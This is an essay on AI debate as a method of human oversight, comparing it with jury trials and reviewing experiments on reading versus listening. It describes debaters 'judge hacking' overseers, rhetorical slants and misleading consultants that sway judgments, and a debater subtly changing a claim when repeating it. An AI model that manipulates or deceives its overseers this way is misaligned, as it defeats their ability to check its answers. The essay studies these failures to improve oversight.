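# Human oversight of spoken AI arguments: what research on jurors predicts

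## AI debate, jury trials and what each asks of a listener

Scalable oversight means methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not check unaided. In one of these methods, debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person, the overseer, picks one. Researchers have tested debate almost entirely on people who read the arguments. Courts have long asked laypeople to decide difficult cases mostly from what they hear, and psychologists have measured how much jurors remember and understand, and what sways them. Their findings may help predict how people will respond when they listen to AI systems argue.

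Suppose a company wants to run an AI-written script that deletes old files from its servers, and the person overseeing it is not a programmer. She listens to two AI systems debate the script for twenty minutes. The first says the script is safe because it deletes files only inside a single folder. The second objects that a file name containing certain characters could send the script outside that folder. The first answers that the script checks every name for those characters. The second replies that the script runs this check before it decodes the name, so an encoded name can pass the check and become dangerous once decoded. After five more exchanges about permissions, backups and similar matters, she has to decide whether the script may run.

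### Debate and consultancy

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a standard example of the problem, in which a model writes code for people who cannot tell just from reading it whether it will work. Scalable oversight methods try to reduce such a question to easier ones that people can judge reliably.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game in which two AI systems see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a person decides which system won. The game is zero-sum, so one system's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each to maximize its chance of winning. The person also needs a rule for deciding, and the paper's example is "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

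AI debate depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. Where the claim holds, a system gains nothing from a falsehood that its opponent can expose, and the best strategy for both systems is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

One of their examples shows how a short debate could settle a question that the overseer cannot answer alone. A system states how many prime numbers there are up to a million. It must also state how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. If the total is false, at least one of those figures is false too. The opponent names the false one, the system splits that half again, and after about twenty splits the dispute is about whether one particular number is prime. The overseer only has to add,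 subtract and check that number.

The general version replaces the human with a fast computer program *H* that says yes or no at the end of the debate. The side arguing for "yes" can always win if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

that is, if it has an opening statement x₀ on question q such that, whatever the reply x₁, it has a further statement x₂, and so on until *H* says yes. If the number of turns may grow in step with a polynomial in the length of the question, perfect play can settle every problem in the class that computer scientists call PSPACE. A program of the same speed that merely checks one system's answer gets only as far as NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to verify once someone supplies them, and most computer scientists believe NP is much smaller. The theorem assumes a checker that never loses its place, though. Someone following twenty splits by ear has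 to remember which figures each side has committed to.

Developers would use the overseer's decision to settle one question and also as the reward in training. To save time, they might train another model to predict overseers' decisions. The debating systems can then learn to provoke mistakes that overseers make regularly. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) describe this danger, which they call "judge hacking", in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

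To test whether having an opponent helps the overseer, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) devised consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A single expert argues for one of two answers, assigned at random, and the overseer may question the expert and chooses when to stop. The researchers doubled the expert's word allowance so that overseers got as much argument per round as in a debate. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. If the raters can't tell true from false, this method teaches the model to sound truthful. Kenton, Goodman and Shah (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate and consultancy with a baseline in which the overseer answers without hearing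 any AI argument. Overseers have usually chosen better after debates than after consultancies.

### A jury trial in the same terms

OpenAI's announcement of the debate proposal, *AI safety via debate* (2018), compared the two AI systems to expert witnesses arguing before a jury. Irving and colleagues thought that knowing when legal argument succeeds or fails in reaching the truth would help people design AI debates, despite the differences between the two.

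In a typical criminal trial in a common-law country, the lawyers open with speeches about what they expect to prove. The prosecution calls its witnesses and questions them, and the defence cross-examines each one. The defence may then call its own witnesses, and the roles reverse. After the closing speeches, the judge instructs the jurors on the law, including what the prosecution must prove and how sure the jurors must be. The jurors then deliberate in private and return a verdict.

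The lawyers correspond to the debating systems and the jurors to the overseer. In both settings, one side wins only if the other loses. Lawyers argue the side they represent, whereas in the original proposal the AI systems choose their own answers and may agree. Most experiments drop this freedom and make one debater defend the wrong answer, so that the overseer has an error to detect. Witnesses and exhibits have no exact equivalent in AI debate. The closest is probably the quotations in the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, where debaters could quote from a story the overseer had not read and the software marked the quotations as genuine.

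The trial judge's instructions serve the same purpose as the sentence about "the most useful true thing", but are far longer. The Scottish Government's *Methods of conveying information to jurors*, a review of international evidence, describes an experiment by Brewer and colleagues in which a serving trial judge spent about ten minutes explaining the law of self-defence alone. Consultancy resembles a hearing with one expert witness and no opposing lawyer, where the juror has to do the cross-examining. An overseer in a consultancy can question the expert directly, but in the American trials that the review covers, jurors who were allowed to ask questions had to submit them to the trial judge, and the lawyers could object.

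### Four ways a listener can fail

The overseer received a rule for deciding before the debate began. Under this rule, a side loses if its opponent exposes one of its claims as misleading, however good its other points are. Irving and colleagues wanted overseers to decide in roughly this way because a single contested point can then decide the debate.

A listener may fail to recall an argument or fail to comprehend it. Recall is how much of what was said she can report afterwards, and by the twentieth minute she may have forgotten the remark about decoding. If she can repeat the remark word for word but does not know why the order of checking and decoding matters, she has failed to comprehend the argument.

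Applied comprehension is the ability to use a rule correctly on facts, as distinct from recognising or repeating it. The overseer may recite her rule perfectly, agree that the second system exposed a misleading claim, and still decide for the first system because it came out ahead in the other five exchanges. Irving and colleagues warned of this mistake, saying that people might find the rule unintuitive and go on believing a debater's more appealing point after the opponent had shown another of that debater's points to be misleading.

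Finally, the overseer's choice can be wrong even when everything else has gone well. Suppose the second system was wrong about the script, which in fact decodes each name before checking it, and the first system didn't point this out. The overseer remembers the exchange, sees why the order would matter, applies her rule as intended, and blocks a script that was safe. The fault lies with the debaters, and no memory aid would have helped her. The choice can also be right when everything else has failed, since an overseer who heard none of the debate and picked one of the two options at random would be right half the time.

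These failures can occur separately, so it matters which of them a study measured. Researchers test recall by having people write down all they remember, or by asking whether particular statements about the evidence are true. The true-or-false test is easier because a detailed statement can jog the memory. To test understanding of the law, Brewer and colleagues combined multiple-choice questions, paraphrasing and short scenarios that participants had to decide. Only the scenarios test whether people can apply the law.

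### How researchers study jurors

In a mock jury study, volunteers judge a staged, recorded or summarised trial. The researcher can show everyone the same evidence and change one thing, such as whether the volunteers may take notes, and can easily score recall against the script. The trials vary widely in realism. ForsterLee and colleagues played 192 members of the public a two-hour audiotape of a civil case, while Rosenhan and colleagues showed 144 students a 75-minute video containing only opening speeches. Some studies leave out deliberation, but Horowitz and Bordens formed 576 people into juries of six or twelve and let them deliberate for up to 75 minutes. Even the best of these trials is much shorter than most real ones, and the verdicts don't affect a real defendant.

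Field studies use real jurors in real trials, so their length and stakes are realistic. But researchers cannot control the evidence, usually cannot listen to the deliberations, and often have to rely on impressions. When Sand and Reiss tried out note-taking in 32 real trials, they surveyed twelve jurors, and their evidence came largely from what trial judges and lawyers thought of the practice.

Heuer and Penrod (1988), in *Increasing Jurors' Participation In Trials*, ran something closer to a laboratory experiment in real courtrooms. They studied two procedures, letting jurors take notes and letting them question witnesses. Twenty-nine Wisconsin trial judges agreed to have each procedure randomly assigned to their trials. The experiment covered 34 civil and 33 criminal trials. The judges, the lawyers and 550 jurors completed questionnaires, and the jurors' questionnaires included multiple-choice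 tests of memory and understanding.

Random assignment makes the design valuable. If trial judges had decided for themselves, they might have allowed notes mainly in long or technical cases, and a simple comparison would then have made note-takers seem to remember less. The design also has weaknesses. Permission to take notes was assigned at random, but jurors chose whether to use it, and only 172 of the 260 who had permission took any notes. Jurors could also take the questionnaire home and post it back. They filled it in 2.1 days after the trial on average, without their notes, so it measured what they still remembered by then rather than what they had known in the jury room. Finally, because everyone on the same jury heard the same case, the 550 jurors provide less information than 550 jurors from separate trials would.

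Neither kind of study can usually show whether a verdict was correct. Researchers studying a real trial have no independent record of the right verdict. They can ask the trial judge which verdict he or she would have reached, but that only adds an opinion. In a mock trial, researchers can write a case to which the law gives a definite answer. The Scottish Government review describes one such study by Horowitz and ForsterLee, who had 195 members of the public watch a one-hour civil trial with four plaintiffs. The script gave the four claims different legal merits, so a jury that applied the instructions properly would know whom to compensate and how much. A verdict counted as correct if it was faithful to the instructions and the script. This is a good test of whether a group can understand and apply what it is told, but it gives little evidence about whether juries find out what really happened.

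Debate researchers can score an overseer's accuracy directly because they pick questions with known answers. Some ask about the plot of a story the overseer hasn't read, while Carro and colleagues used pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments. Jury researchers mostly score memory and understanding, which are supposed to lead to accurate judgments.

### Written and spoken debate

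Debate researchers have also almost always used text, and often make it part of how they define debate. In Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), the overseer sees "the transcript of the debate", and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) uses the same setup. Michael and colleagues gave their overseers a screen with the full transcript on one side and the quotations, in story order, on the other. Their sessions averaged about 1,000 words. Carro and colleagues limited each debater to three turns of at most 100 words, or 600 words in all, partly to keep people's attention. Twenty minutes of speech at an ordinary pace is around 3,000 words, and a listener can't scroll back.

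No published experiment appears to have had people listen to two AI systems argue and then scored their choices against a known answer. One of the few events that come close is a 2019 debate over preschool subsidies between IBM's Project Debater, a system with a synthetic voice, and the debating champion Harish Natarajan. Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans* reports that they argued before a live audience of about 800. The two sides gave alternating four-minute speeches and two-minute closing statements. The audience voted before and after, and the side that gained more votes won, according to the project's leader, Noam Slonim, in Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*. The vote measured persuasion and could not have measured accuracy, because there is no agreed right answer on whether to subsidise preschools.

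*Knowing Ourselves Through Others* (Matsuda, Takezawa and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the twenty-minute case. Teams of Japanese school students built talking "digital humans" that debated one another aloud for about 20 minutes, with opening speeches, cross-examination, rebuttals and closing arguments. A panel of three held up placards to name the winner. But the topics were again matters of policy, such as basic income, and the panel gave weight to technical quality and entertainment. In *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (2026), 203 business students held 957 debates with an AI system, 48% of them by voice, but the listener was the AI's opponent and gave no verdict.

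In 2018, OpenAI's staff played a guessing game with a right answer. Two players saw a photograph of a cat or a dog. One tried to convince a third player, who could not see the photograph, that it showed a cat, and the other that it showed a dog. The players could be in the same room and talk. The honest player tended to win, but both debaters were human, and Irving and colleagues left formal experiments for later.

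## How accurately people judge AI debates they read

In the first formal experiments on written debates, the arguments did not help the people judging them. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid freelance writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer to questions about science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short extracts from the story. Then 194 crowd workers had 90 seconds per question to choose between the two answers. They could always open the story but did not have time to read it all. They did better when they also had the extracts, but adding the arguments did not help further.

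The writers had worked separately, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in a bad argument. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of rebuttals. Its 16 overseers, the better half of a pilot group, had up to five minutes for each judgment. They answered correctly 74.8% of the time with only the story and the extracts, and 72.2% of the time when they also had the arguments and rebuttals, a difference that was not statistically significant. Overseers could also abstain, and when the researchers changed the bonuses to favour abstaining, the arguments still made no reliable difference.

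In both experiments, people could look for the answer in the story itself. A debate may add little when the overseer can read the source text.

### When only the debaters have read the text

Michael and colleagues used the same kind of question but did not let overseers read the story. Nineteen people, twelve of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and overseers. Overseers chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The researchers estimated that nobody could score much above 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had faulty answers.

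The presence of an opponent seems to explain this gap better than the quotations do. Consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than two debaters did together, yet overseers still did worse with consultants. When the consultant was defending the wrong answer, overseers believed it 40% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers introduced consultancy about four months after they began collecting debates, and the mix of participants had changed by then.

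Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Overseers were right after 78% of AI debates and 80% of AI consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as the humans did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates was material it had already used. It was also bad at defending false answers. Overseers were right 87% of the time when an AI consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one.

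Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found a clear benefit from AI debaters. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used a model to pick the most persuasive. Each debate had three rounds and at most 900 words, and software marked every quotation that matched the story. People chose correctly 88% of the time after debates, 78% after consultancies, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Letting people question the debaters between rounds did not change their accuracy.

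These overseers had a lot of practice. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people, trained them, and kept 21 based on their explanations and how well they agreed with one another. The overseers could also trust the marked quotations completely. Without such marks, the researchers point out, a debater defending the wrong answer could make up a different story, and someone who hadn't read the real one couldn't tell.

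Another reason for caution about the comparison with consultancy is that the researchers made their consultants defend the wrong answer half the time, whereas a company would normally just ask its best model for an answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, call this second arrangement open consultancy. They knew of no published test in which human overseers did better with a scalable oversight method than with open consultancy using one of the most capable modern models. Their own two studies found no overall advantage for the methods they tried. An opponent clearly helps when the adviser is as likely to defend the wrong answer as the right one. But if a model is right 95% of the time, an overseer who simply believes it will be too. Average accuracy in these debates never got that high, so the case for debate is strongest where nobody knows how far to trust the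 model.

### Claims on which people already have a view

In the story experiments, overseers had no reason to favour either answer at the start. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied questions on which people often favour one answer from the start. They used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that home-made cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. From 650 candidates they chose 68 overseers, half with mainstream views on the pandemic and half with sceptical ones.

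Each overseer first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They then went through three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, could ask questions in each round, and answered again at the end. The debaters and consultants were all GPT-4o and had reference sources to cite. A session took about 11 minutes. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies.

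Consultancy left average accuracy almost unchanged, but it changed many individual answers. Only 49.3% of overseers who started with the right answer kept it after meeting a consultant who defended the wrong one, while 74.7% of those who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one when their consultant defended it. Because about half of the consultants defended the wrong answer, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

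Debate raised the accuracy of both groups by about seven points. Under consultancy, the mainstream group's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 56.0%, while the sceptics' rose from 59.3% to 64.3%. Debate therefore had a large advantage over consultancy for the mainstream group, but for the sceptics the advantage was under five points and not statistically significant. Because each person judged several claims, the effective sample sizes are smaller than the number of judgements.

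Carro and colleagues (October 2026) gave each person only one claim to judge. Most people know little about their topics, which included supercomputers, lab-grown embryo models and supersonic airliners. Each topic had ten pairs of true and false statements. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights. The false one was that the government funded exploratory research into such flights, then lost interest because they weren't viable.

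Participants were native English speakers recruited online. They picked the statement they believed and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, answered an attention-check question, and chose again. The researchers made sure that about half began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

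Of the 92 people who read a debate, 41.3% were right beforehand and 57.6% afterwards. The starting figure was below chance mainly because people with the false general belief were right only 20% of the time. Of the 54 who began with the wrong statement, 19 switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who began with the right statement abandoned it. Readers seem to have told good arguments from bad ones, since confused people would have switched in both directions at similar rates.

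That is roughly what happened in consultancy. Among the 80 people in that group, 16 switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one, so accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73, while it rose from 58 to 68 among people who read debates. An overseer who has just heard one fluent expert may feel much surer without being right more often.

The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but 57.6% is a low score. Someone deciding 92 times by coin toss would score at least that well about one time in eleven. One likely reason for the low score is that the debaters had no hidden text to quote from. In a debate about the supersonic ban, one side said that Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976, and the other replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist. A reader who has never heard of Concorde has nothing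 to check either claim against.

A further experiment tested whether reading a debate teaches people something about the topic as a whole. In it, 89 people read a debate about one statement and then judged a different pair of statements on the same topic. They were right 50.6% of the time on the first pair, before the debate, and 58.4% of the time on the new pair, after it. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over. The margin of error on the second figure runs from 49% to 67%, though, so the improvement could easily be chance.

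People who were more confident after a debate were more likely to be right. In a pool that included people who later judged in panels, accuracy was 61.3% overall and 74.0% among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more. A developer could act only on confident decisions, but this would leave many questions unsettled.

The researchers kept the debates short to hold people's attention, but they still excluded participants who failed the attention question or finished suspiciously fast. Across all their experiments with people, they kept 507 of roughly 690 recruits.

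### When one side has a rhetorical advantage

Debate can only reward honesty if overseers respond more to an argument's substance than to its style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how far style alone can sway overseers. For each of four detective stories with a known culprit, they had one AI debater accuse the culprit and another accuse an innocent suspect. Both debaters worked from the full story, which the overseer had not read. They could interpret the facts as they liked but were told not to invent any.

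Each story had one plain debate and 16 versions that gave one side one of four kinds of rhetorical advantage. The advantage went to the side accusing the real culprit in half of these versions and to the side accusing the innocent suspect in the other half. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a side, earning a small bonus if they chose correctly.

Across the four devices together, the advantage shifted choices by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that had it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), enough to turn an even split into about 59 to 41. Estimates for the separate devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. With only about 75 people per device, the experiment was too small to show whether each one works or which works best.

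Liu and colleagues also screened the slanted debates with six AI models, keeping a debate only if it moved at least one model towards the favoured side and none away from it. The rhetoric in an ordinary debate might therefore be less effective. But training would reward the debating systems for whatever wins, which is a similar kind of selection repeated many more times.

Only 30% of the 297 people who read a slanted debate correctly named the favoured side afterwards. Many people also suspected a slant where there was none, as 49% of those who read a plain debate reported biased arguing, compared with 55% of those who read a slanted one. People who correctly named the favoured side were less likely to have chosen it (48%, compared with 63% for everyone else), but they were no better at finding the culprit. This makes sense because the favoured side was telling the truth about half the time,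 so readers who distrusted the more polished side would sometimes reject the truth.

The paper's figures imply that only about 51.5% of all participants identified the culprit, and they did no better with plain debates than with slanted ones. Speaking order also made a difference. The questions were hard by design, since the innocent suspect in each debate was the one earlier readers of the story had most suspected. Among the people who explained their choices, accuracy ranged from 29% to 72% across the four stories, so a different set of stories could have produced a quite different average. Nobody judged the cases without a debate, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the debates helped or hurt.

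### How far the reading results carry over to listening

| Experiment | Subject | Before or without a debate | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, with rebuttals | Stories the overseer could open | 74.8% | not tested | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Hidden stories | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | Hidden stories | not tested | 80% | 78% |
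| Khan and colleagues | Hidden stories | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 claims | 63.2% | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Science and technology | 41.3% | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| Liu and colleagues | Detective stories | not tested | not tested | about 51.5% |

People who read short AI debates judge them correctly between about 50% and 88% of the time. The high scores come from practised overseers who could rely on verified quotations, and the low ones from members of the public who had nothing to check the arguments against. The experiments differ in too many other ways to tell how much practice and verified quotations each contribute, but untrained people judging claims with no checkable source will probably score well below 88%.

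Readers can miss clear arguments even with the text in front of them. Michael and colleagues reviewed the roughly two dozen human debates that ended in a wrong decision and recorded everything that had gone wrong in each. The most common problem, in 46% of them, was that the honest debater had failed to make good use of the evidence. In 38%, the overseer had missed a clear argument by the honest debater, and in 25%, the overseer had stopped the debate after a single round, before either side could answer the other. Poor use of evidence would be just as likely in a spoken debate, but overseers would be more likely to miss an argument because they couldn't go back and reread it.

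Readers in these experiments could easily reread earlier arguments. Khan and colleagues gave their overseers the whole transcript. Liu and colleagues made people open the six turns in order and wait before moving on, but earlier turns stayed available. Readers could also slow down at a difficult step, compare two conflicting sentences side by side, and see at a glance which words were a verified quotation. In a spoken debate, a voice would have to announce where each quotation began and ended, and the listener would have to remember it.

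The debates were short as well. Even the 900 words that Khan and colleagues allowed would take only about six minutes to read aloud, compared with twenty for the argument over the file-deleting script. A listener would have far more to keep in mind than any of these readers did. The reading experiments don't show how much that would reduce her accuracy, because none of them tested people who couldn't look back.

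## How listening differs from reading

The speaker sets the pace, and in a live debate a listener has no text to go back to if she wants to check an earlier sentence. The overseer of the file-deleting script therefore has to remember whatever she will need later.

The first limit on a listener is working memory, which holds and combines a small amount of new information for a short time. Chen, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *The Relationship Between Cognitive Offloading and the Transient Information Effect*, explain that the load on working memory depends on how many pieces of information a person must consider together. Their example is a student solving (a + b)/c = d for a. They count nine elements in the equation and two in the instruction, and the student also needs the rules of algebra. On paper, a beginner can look at one part at a time. If a teacher only says the problem aloud, the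 beginner may not be able to make sense of it at all. An experienced mathematician recognises the whole problem as one familiar item and has little trouble either way.

The argument about decoding is hard for the same reason. The overseer hears that the script decodes a file name only after checking it. To see why that matters, she must already have in mind that a file name can arrive encoded, that the script checks names for certain characters, and that the check misses those characters while they are encoded. A programmer might recognise a familiar kind of bug at once. But scalable oversight exists for questions that overseers can't settle unaided, so they will often be in the beginner's position.

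### When step 12 depends on step 2

At 150 spoken words a minute, a 600-word debate takes 4 minutes and a 10,000-word explanation takes about 67. Suppose each has 20 steps of equal length, and a listener must remember step 2 to understand step 12. In the debate, each step lasts 12 seconds, so the listener has to remember step 2 through the nine steps in between, which take just under two minutes.

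In the long explanation, step 2 ends after 6 minutes 40 seconds, and step 12 begins 30 minutes and 4,500 words later. The listener can't hold a sentence in working memory for that long while attending to everything else, so she depends on having understood step 2 well enough to store it in long-term memory. She may have had no reason to think it was important when she heard it.

A listener is more likely to have forgotten a premise she needs when a step draws on several earlier ones. If she has a 90% chance of remembering any one premise, and step 12 needs three, her chance of remembering all three is about 73%, assuming she forgets each independently. A reader forgets too, but she can turn back and, at ordinary reading speed, could reread all 500 words of step 2 in about two minutes, or the one sentence she needs in a few seconds.

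Reading is faster than ordinary speech, though by less than people used to think. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. The estimate for reading aloud was 183. Kuperman, Kyröläinen and colleagues (2021), in *A Lingering Question Addressed*, measured reading and listening in the same people with matched texts. Participants read at 269 words a minute on average. They understood speech as well at 270 words a minute as at slower rates, but their comprehension dropped steeply at 315.

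| Pace | Words a minute | 600-word debate | 10,000-word explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | 150 | 4 minutes | 67 minutes |
| Reading aloud (Brysbaert) | 183 | 3.3 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Silent reading of non-fiction (Brysbaert) | 238 | 2.5 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Fast speech that people still understood (Kuperman and colleagues) | 270 | 2.2 minutes | 37 minutes |

The slowness of speech is the easiest part of the problem to fix. An overseer who played a recording at 1.8 times normal speed would finish before the average reader, and would have to remember step 2 for under 17 minutes instead of 30. But she may not be able to follow a dense technical argument at that speed. Reading speed varies a lot around its average within a text, because readers can slow down at a difficult sentence, while a recording continues at the same pace.

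### What happens when researchers compare the two

Despite these differences, listeners on average understand about as much as readers. Clinton-Lisell (2021) combined 46 studies with 4,687 participants in a meta-analysis and found a difference of g = 0.07 in favour of reading, which was not statistically significant. The measure g is the gap between two groups' average scores, in standard deviations. A gap of 0.07 would put the average reader ahead of about 53% of listeners, where 50% would mean no difference.

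The kind of question mattered more. Readers and listeners did equally well on literal questions, which ask for something the text states (g = −0.01). Readers did better on inferential questions, which ask for something the text only implies (g = 0.36, p = .02), enough to put the average reader ahead of about 64% of listeners. The inferential result is probably more relevant to AI debate, because an overseer has to work out whether one statement undermines another, perhaps one made several minutes earlier, and rarely has to report what a debater said.

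Control over pace seems to matter too, although the evidence is weaker. Readers who set their own pace had a small advantage over listeners (g = 0.13, p = .049). When the experimenter set the pace, listeners did better (g = −0.32), but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance. If the second result is real, people reading on-screen text that advances automatically may lose most of reading's advantage over listening.

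Length is harder to study, because a longer passage usually contains more information. Educational psychologists use the term "transient information effect" for the loss of learning when information disappears before people have processed it. In the best-known demonstration, *Cognitive load theory, modality of presentation and the transient information effect*, Leahy and Sweller (2011) taught primary school pupils to read a temperature graph. All the pupils saw the graph, while some heard the explanation and others read it.

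Most earlier research had found that people learn more from a picture when they hear the explanation than when they read it. In Leahy and Sweller's first experiment, with 24 pupils, those who read the explanation did better. Leahy and Sweller suspected that the spoken passages were too long to process before they were gone. They shortened both the spoken and the written versions and ran the experiment again with 64 pupils, and this time the listeners did better.

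The memory account predicts this result, but these were small experiments with children. The long and short passages were also in separate experiments, so some other difference between the two groups of pupils could have contributed. We also can't tell from the result at what length an adult would start to lose track. The limit probably isn't a fixed number of minutes, because it depends heavily on what the listener already knows and how often later steps refer to earlier ones.

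### Where speech does as well or better

The second experiment suggests that little is lost when short messages are spoken rather than written. Debaters could take advantage of this by restating in each turn the claim they are answering and the facts they rely on. In the debate about prime numbers, for example, a debater could repeat the disputed count before each split, so that the listener would not have to remember figures from ten splits earlier.

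Speech can also work better than text when there is something to look at. Leahy, Chandler and Sweller (2003), in *When Auditory Presentations Should and Should not be a Component*, found that people learned more from visual material with a spoken explanation than from the visual material alone when neither part made sense without the other. The advantage did not appear when the spoken text was unnecessary and resembled text already on display. A listener can keep looking at a diagram while hearing it explained, whereas a reader has to look back and forth between the diagram and the text. For the file-deleting script, a diagram of a name passing through the check and then the decoder would also stay in view after that part of the explanation had ended.

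Some people find reading difficult. *A meta-analytic review of comprehension deficits in students with dyslexia* (Georgiou, Martinez and colleagues, 2021) combined 76 studies and found a very large gap in reading comprehension between people with dyslexia and others of the same age (g = 1.43). The average person with dyslexia would score below about 92% of the comparison group. But people with dyslexia also did significantly worse at listening comprehension, so replacing text with speech would not remove all of the difficulty.

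Practice may also matter. In a review of research on voice systems, Ji, Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues (2024) report that sighted people are generally worse than people with a visual impairment at understanding information by ear. An overseer who listens to debates every day might therefore do better than volunteers in a one-off experiment, though nobody seems to have tested this.

One compromise is to show people the text while a voice reads it aloud, as some courts do with jury instructions. Clinton-Lisell (2023), in *Does Reading while Listening to Text Improve Comprehension Compared to Reading Only?*, found no reliable benefit over reading alone when readers set their own pace (g = 0.06, 95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.19). Struggling readers may benefit, but there are too few studies to be sure. For most overseers who already have a transcript, the voice probably adds little to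 comprehension, though it may still affect how persuaded they are.

### When a voice assistant reads out opposing views

Comprehension studies rarely present opposing arguments. Research on spoken conversational search, in which people ask a question aloud and hear the answer, is closer to debate. For example, someone might ask a voice assistant whether a universal basic income would be good for society and hear arguments for and against it.

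Ji and colleagues, most of them at RMIT University in Melbourne, give reasons to expect more bias when people listen to answers than when they read them on a screen. A listener may take in only the first few sentences and base her conclusion on them. Following speech takes effort that she could otherwise spend on questioning what she hears. She also lacks visual cues such as bold type and links to sources. If an answer is too long, she may ask for a shorter one, which could leave out one side of the argument.

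These are reasons to do experiments, but few have been done. Ji and colleagues tabulated earlier work and found studies of cognitive bias in on-screen search but none in voice search. In their own pilot, seven participants listened to search results of about a minute each while sensors recorded their brain activity and skin conductance. The pilot was a trial of the equipment and did not test for bias.

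*Towards Investigating Biases in Spoken Conversational Search* (Pathiyan Cherumanal, Scholer and colleagues, 2024) proposed an experiment on how the order and balance of spoken viewpoints affect people's attitudes. The group does not appear to have published results from it.

The plan builds on an on-screen experiment in *This Is Not What We Ordered* (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021). People with mild opinions saw search results that were balanced overall but varied in how far the ranking favoured one side. The ranking made no difference to attitude change. An exploratory analysis gave some support to a different explanation of how biased search results influence people, which is that they adopt whichever view they see most. It would be risky to assume the same for speech, because listeners, unlike readers, can't skip to the sixth result without hearing the first five.

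*From SERPs to Sound* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment with AI-generated speech. The analysis covered 483 Americans, each of whom used a page of search results and listened to a podcast on the same disputed topic, such as gun control or whether obesity is a disease. About half began with the podcast. The podcasts came from NotebookLM, a Google tool that turns documents into a conversation between two synthetic voices. Both the page and the podcast favoured one side, favoured the other, or were balanced. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a seven-point scale at the start, after the first medium and after the second.

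Wang and colleagues' analysis doesn't really support their claim that people who heard the podcast first changed their attitudes more. The order of the media had no significant effect on attitude change. The significant difference between the two groups, 0.38 points, was in the attitudes they started with. By the end, 17.7% of the podcast-first group and 15.4% of the search-first group had switched sides, while about 41% of each group had not changed their attitudes at all.

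The ratings after the first medium are more informative, because each person had met only one medium by then. A podcast favouring the statement raised agreement by 0.64 points more than a balanced podcast did (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 1.25). Search pages favouring the statement had no such effect. But every search page contained as many results for the statement as against it, and only the ranking was slanted, whereas the researchers told NotebookLM to concentrate on one side. The podcasts' greater one-sidedness, rather than listening itself, may therefore explain their larger effect. Wang and colleagues also mention an earlier, preliminary comparison of the two media that found no significant difference in attitude change.

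None of these topics had a correct answer that researchers could score, so even a clear effect would have shown only that speech changes minds. It would not have shown whether speech moves listeners toward the correct answer, as an overseer needs it to.

### Replay, pausing and search

A recording removes some of these handicaps. Unlike a juror listening to a witness, the listener can pause to think whenever she likes. But if she has forgotten something, she needs to replay it, which is slow. To check step 2 of the long explanation, she must first find it and then listen for up to 3 minutes 20 seconds. Doing this for ten of the later steps would add more than half an hour to a recording that already lasts over an hour.

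A transcript is much quicker to search than a recording. The overseer could type "decode" and see every sentence in which either system used the word. Readers can also scan a page for a phrase without reading all of it, which Brysbaert treats as a separate activity from reading. But an overseer who settles the hard points this way is reading the debate instead of listening to it when it matters most.

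She could instead ask a debater to repeat what it said. This is convenient but less safe than replaying the recording, because the debater is arguing to win and could slightly change an awkward claim when repeating it. A listener who needs the reminder would have trouble noticing the change.

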